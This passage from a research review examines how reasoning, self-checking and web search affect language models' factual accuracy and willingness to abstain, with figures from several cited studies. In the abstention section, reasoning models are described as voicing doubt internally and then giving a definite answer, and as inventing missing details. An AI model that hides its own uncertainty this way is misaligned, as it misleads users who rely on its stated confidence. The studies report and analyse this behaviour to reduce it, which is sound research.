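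Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, its accuracy on *SimpleQA Verified* was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. Adding more of this text stopped helping beyond about 2,000 tokens. Recalling related facts also helps. The model gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal without reasoning, but got it right when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. It was also right when the researchers switched reasoning off and gave it the list without the statement that identified the tenth king.

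A model that recalls facts this way can invent some of the related facts. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the facts in each piece of its own reasoning, this time with web search. On *SimpleQA Verified*, 41.4% of final answers were right when all the facts were correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions tend to produce both invented facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts that contained an invented fact were still right less often. A model that is unsure of a fact in its reasoning should therefore carry that doubt into its answer.

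Reasoning mainly recovers facts that a model has already stored. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered only 5% to 15% of the facts that models had not stored, a much smaller share than for stored facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that, by default, reasoning models don't search their stored knowledge as well as they could, and that reinforcement learning improves this.

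For the very obscure facts that Aijaz and colleagues studied, reasoning made little difference. It raised the share of facts that Gemma-4-12B securely knew from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. Changing the reasoning setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B from low to high lengthened its average reasoning from 73 to 1,420 tokens and raised the share of Arabic facts it knew from 11.5% to 16.1%. Even this gain may be overstated, because nearly half the attempts at the high setting ran out of space before the model finished reasoning, and the figures leave out many of the affected facts.

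In every model tested, at least 98.8% of the reasoning tokens for unknown facts came before a wrong answer. Much of this follows from the definition, because a fact counts as unknown only if at most one of a model's eight answers is right, so at least seven-eighths of the answers must be wrong. The remaining 11 points or so show that reasoning rarely produced even one right answer. Some of the "wrong" answers may have been admissions of ignorance, since the grading program never counted a hedged answer as right.

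Gemma-4-12B and gpt-oss-120B wrote about twice as much reasoning for unknown facts as for known ones, but Qwen3.6-35B did not. Unusually long reasoning about a simple question might therefore be a sign that some models don't know the answer, and a developer could use it as a cue for the model to express doubt.

### Reasoning can make models less willing to abstain

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary assistants they were built from. On questions that called for abstaining, the reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They abstained less even in mathematics and science, which reasoning training usually covers. When a problem lacked a necessary detail, they often made one up.

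The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally assess whether a problem is solvable but don't use that assessment to abstain. In these cases, the models had some of the information they needed to hedge suitably but left it out of the answer.

The same training made the models more accurate and less willing to admit ignorance, so the two remedies conflict here. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect this happens because the training rewards definite, correct answers. They also tracked an assistant through several stages of training and found that it got worse at abstaining during the stage that rewarded answers a program could check. If the reward is the cause, developers can reduce the conflict by also rewarding honest doubt. A system prompt describing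 when to abstain helped both kinds of model, though Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it solves the underlying problem.

### A gate that has the answer key

Aijaz and colleagues recommend that a system check whether it knows a fact before it puts effort into an answer. They simulated this check using the eight answers already collected for each fact. The check draws one answer at random. If that answer is right, the system draws another from the remaining seven and gives it to the user. If it is wrong, the system abstains. The table shows the results for Gemma-4-12B in Arabic.

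| System | Right answers | Confident errors | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% |
| Reasons first | 11.9% | 87.8% | 0.3% |
| Answers only if the gate allows it | 6.9% | 1.6% | 91.5% |
| Uses perfect search when the gate refuses | 87.3% | 1.6% | 11.1% |

The gate cuts confident errors from 90.3% to 1.6% and lowers accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, but it needs the answer key to do this. A real system can't check whether its first answer is right, and if it could, it wouldn't need a second answer.

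Suppose the model names Marwede's birthplace correctly in seven of its eight answers. The first answer has a 7/8 chance of passing the gate, and the second then has a 6/7 chance of being right. The user gets the right town 75% of the time, a wrong town 12.5% of the time and an abstention 12.5% of the time. If the model instead names the same wrong town all eight times, the gate blocks it every time. A system that relied on agreement among answers would let that error through, because all eight answers agree. The gate is therefore best at removing honest mistakes, which are the hardest errors to detect in practice.

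The simulation uses the answer key, so it gives only a bound on what this kind of gate could achieve. A deployable gate would need something like a probe instead. Aijaz and colleagues' probe for this model had an AUROC of 0.92 when they left out the weakly known facts. If a probe did as well across all the facts, and its scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, reducing confident errors to 1.6% would lower accuracy to about 4%. At an AUROC of 0.85, accuracy would be about 2%.

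Aijaz and colleagues say that the last row of the table is also an upper limit, because they assume that a search always finds the right Wikipedia passage and that the model answers correctly whenever the passage is sufficient. The row still shows how much more a user could gain from search than from further reasoning when the model lacks a fact.

### Searching for what the model already knows

Search greatly expands what a system can answer, but Yona and colleagues argue that it makes awareness of uncertainty more important. The model has to decide when to search and how much to trust a source that contradicts its own answer.

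Tang and colleagues found that an agent, a model that works in several steps and can use tools, doesn't learn when to search just by being rewarded for right answers. By step 50 of training, the agent searched on nearly every question. Later, about half its searches came after it had found enough evidence. Deducting a fixed number of points for each search did not solve the problem, because the agent stopped making searches it needed, and its training collapsed around step 250.

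Their method, SAAS, adjusts the charge to what the agent currently knows. The agent tries each question several times with search switched off and several times with it on:

- If it is right often enough without search, every search costs points.
- If it is right only with search, the only searches that cost points are those beyond the smallest number that led to a right answer.
- If the result is unclear, searching costs nothing.

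The penalty for searching applies only when the final answer is right, so the agent can't improve its score by skipping a search and giving a wrong answer. It also starts only after the agent has learned to search well.

Across seven sets of questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with SAAS made 0.97 searches per question and answered 48.7% correctly. With HiPRAG, an earlier method that also tries to limit searching, the figures were 2.19 searches and 49.8%. The SAAS model also searched more on PopQA, which covers many obscure subjects, than on TriviaQA. For this model, awareness of where its knowledge ends more than halved searches but did not make answers more accurate. A smaller model did better on both measures with SAAS than with HiPRAG.

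*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines stronger agents on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, and finds that they often use search to confirm what they already suspect. Without search, one agent answered 44.5% of the questions correctly in at least one of four attempts. When the agents could search, more than half of their queries came from their own reasoning rather than from anything they had read. When a search returned evidence for the right answer, they used it less than a third of the time.

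The researchers then left the search tool on but removed every document that supported the right answer. Six agents had answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly without search, but they answered only 6.2% correctly with the altered search tool. An agent that knew its own limits would presumably have kept its better-founded answers. But some of the remaining documents looked relevant and could have misled a careful reader too. An agent may also sensibly drop an answer it can't support, and the score doesn't distinguish dropped answers from wrong ones.

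The researchers also wrote 335 questions that depend on little-known facts from the previous 90 days, which the agents could not have learned in training. Without search, every agent got fewer than 2% right. With search, they scored about 25 to 40 percentage points lower than on BrowseComp, even though the two tests took people similar effort. Search therefore works best on subjects close to what an agent already knows, and even with search, an agent's answers about unfamiliar subjects need suitable hedges.

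### Does work on hedging take effort from accuracy?

Yona and colleagues argue that developers already have strong incentives to add knowledge to their models, and that they should continue to do so. This is their reply to the possible objection that developers who work on hedging will spend less effort on accuracy. Users' preference for decisive answers strengthens the reply, because it makes developers more likely to neglect hedging than accuracy.

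But the reply doesn't settle how to divide a fixed budget. Suppose half the effort on a remedy produces half its effect. In the example with 1,000 questions, splitting the effort evenly would turn a quarter of the wrong answers into right ones, leaving 75 sure and 225 unsure errors. The model would hedge only half of the unsure errors, so about 188 confident errors would remain, compared with 100 if the developer worked only on hedging. But the model would also give 700 right answers instead of 600. The better choice depends on how much the developer values an extra right answer compared with one fewer confident error.

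The two remedies compete less than this suggests because they need different resources. Adding knowledge requires large amounts of text and computation in the first stage of training, whereas Liu, Caciularu and colleagues made small models much more faithful with 2,000 training questions.

Training a model to hedge can reduce its accuracy, as Faithful Uncertainty Tuning did for Qwen3 8B. But Liu, Caciularu and colleagues' method, which also rewards right answers, did not. The risk of losing accuracy is therefore a good reason to reject some ways of teaching a model to hedge, but a weak reason not to teach hedging at all.
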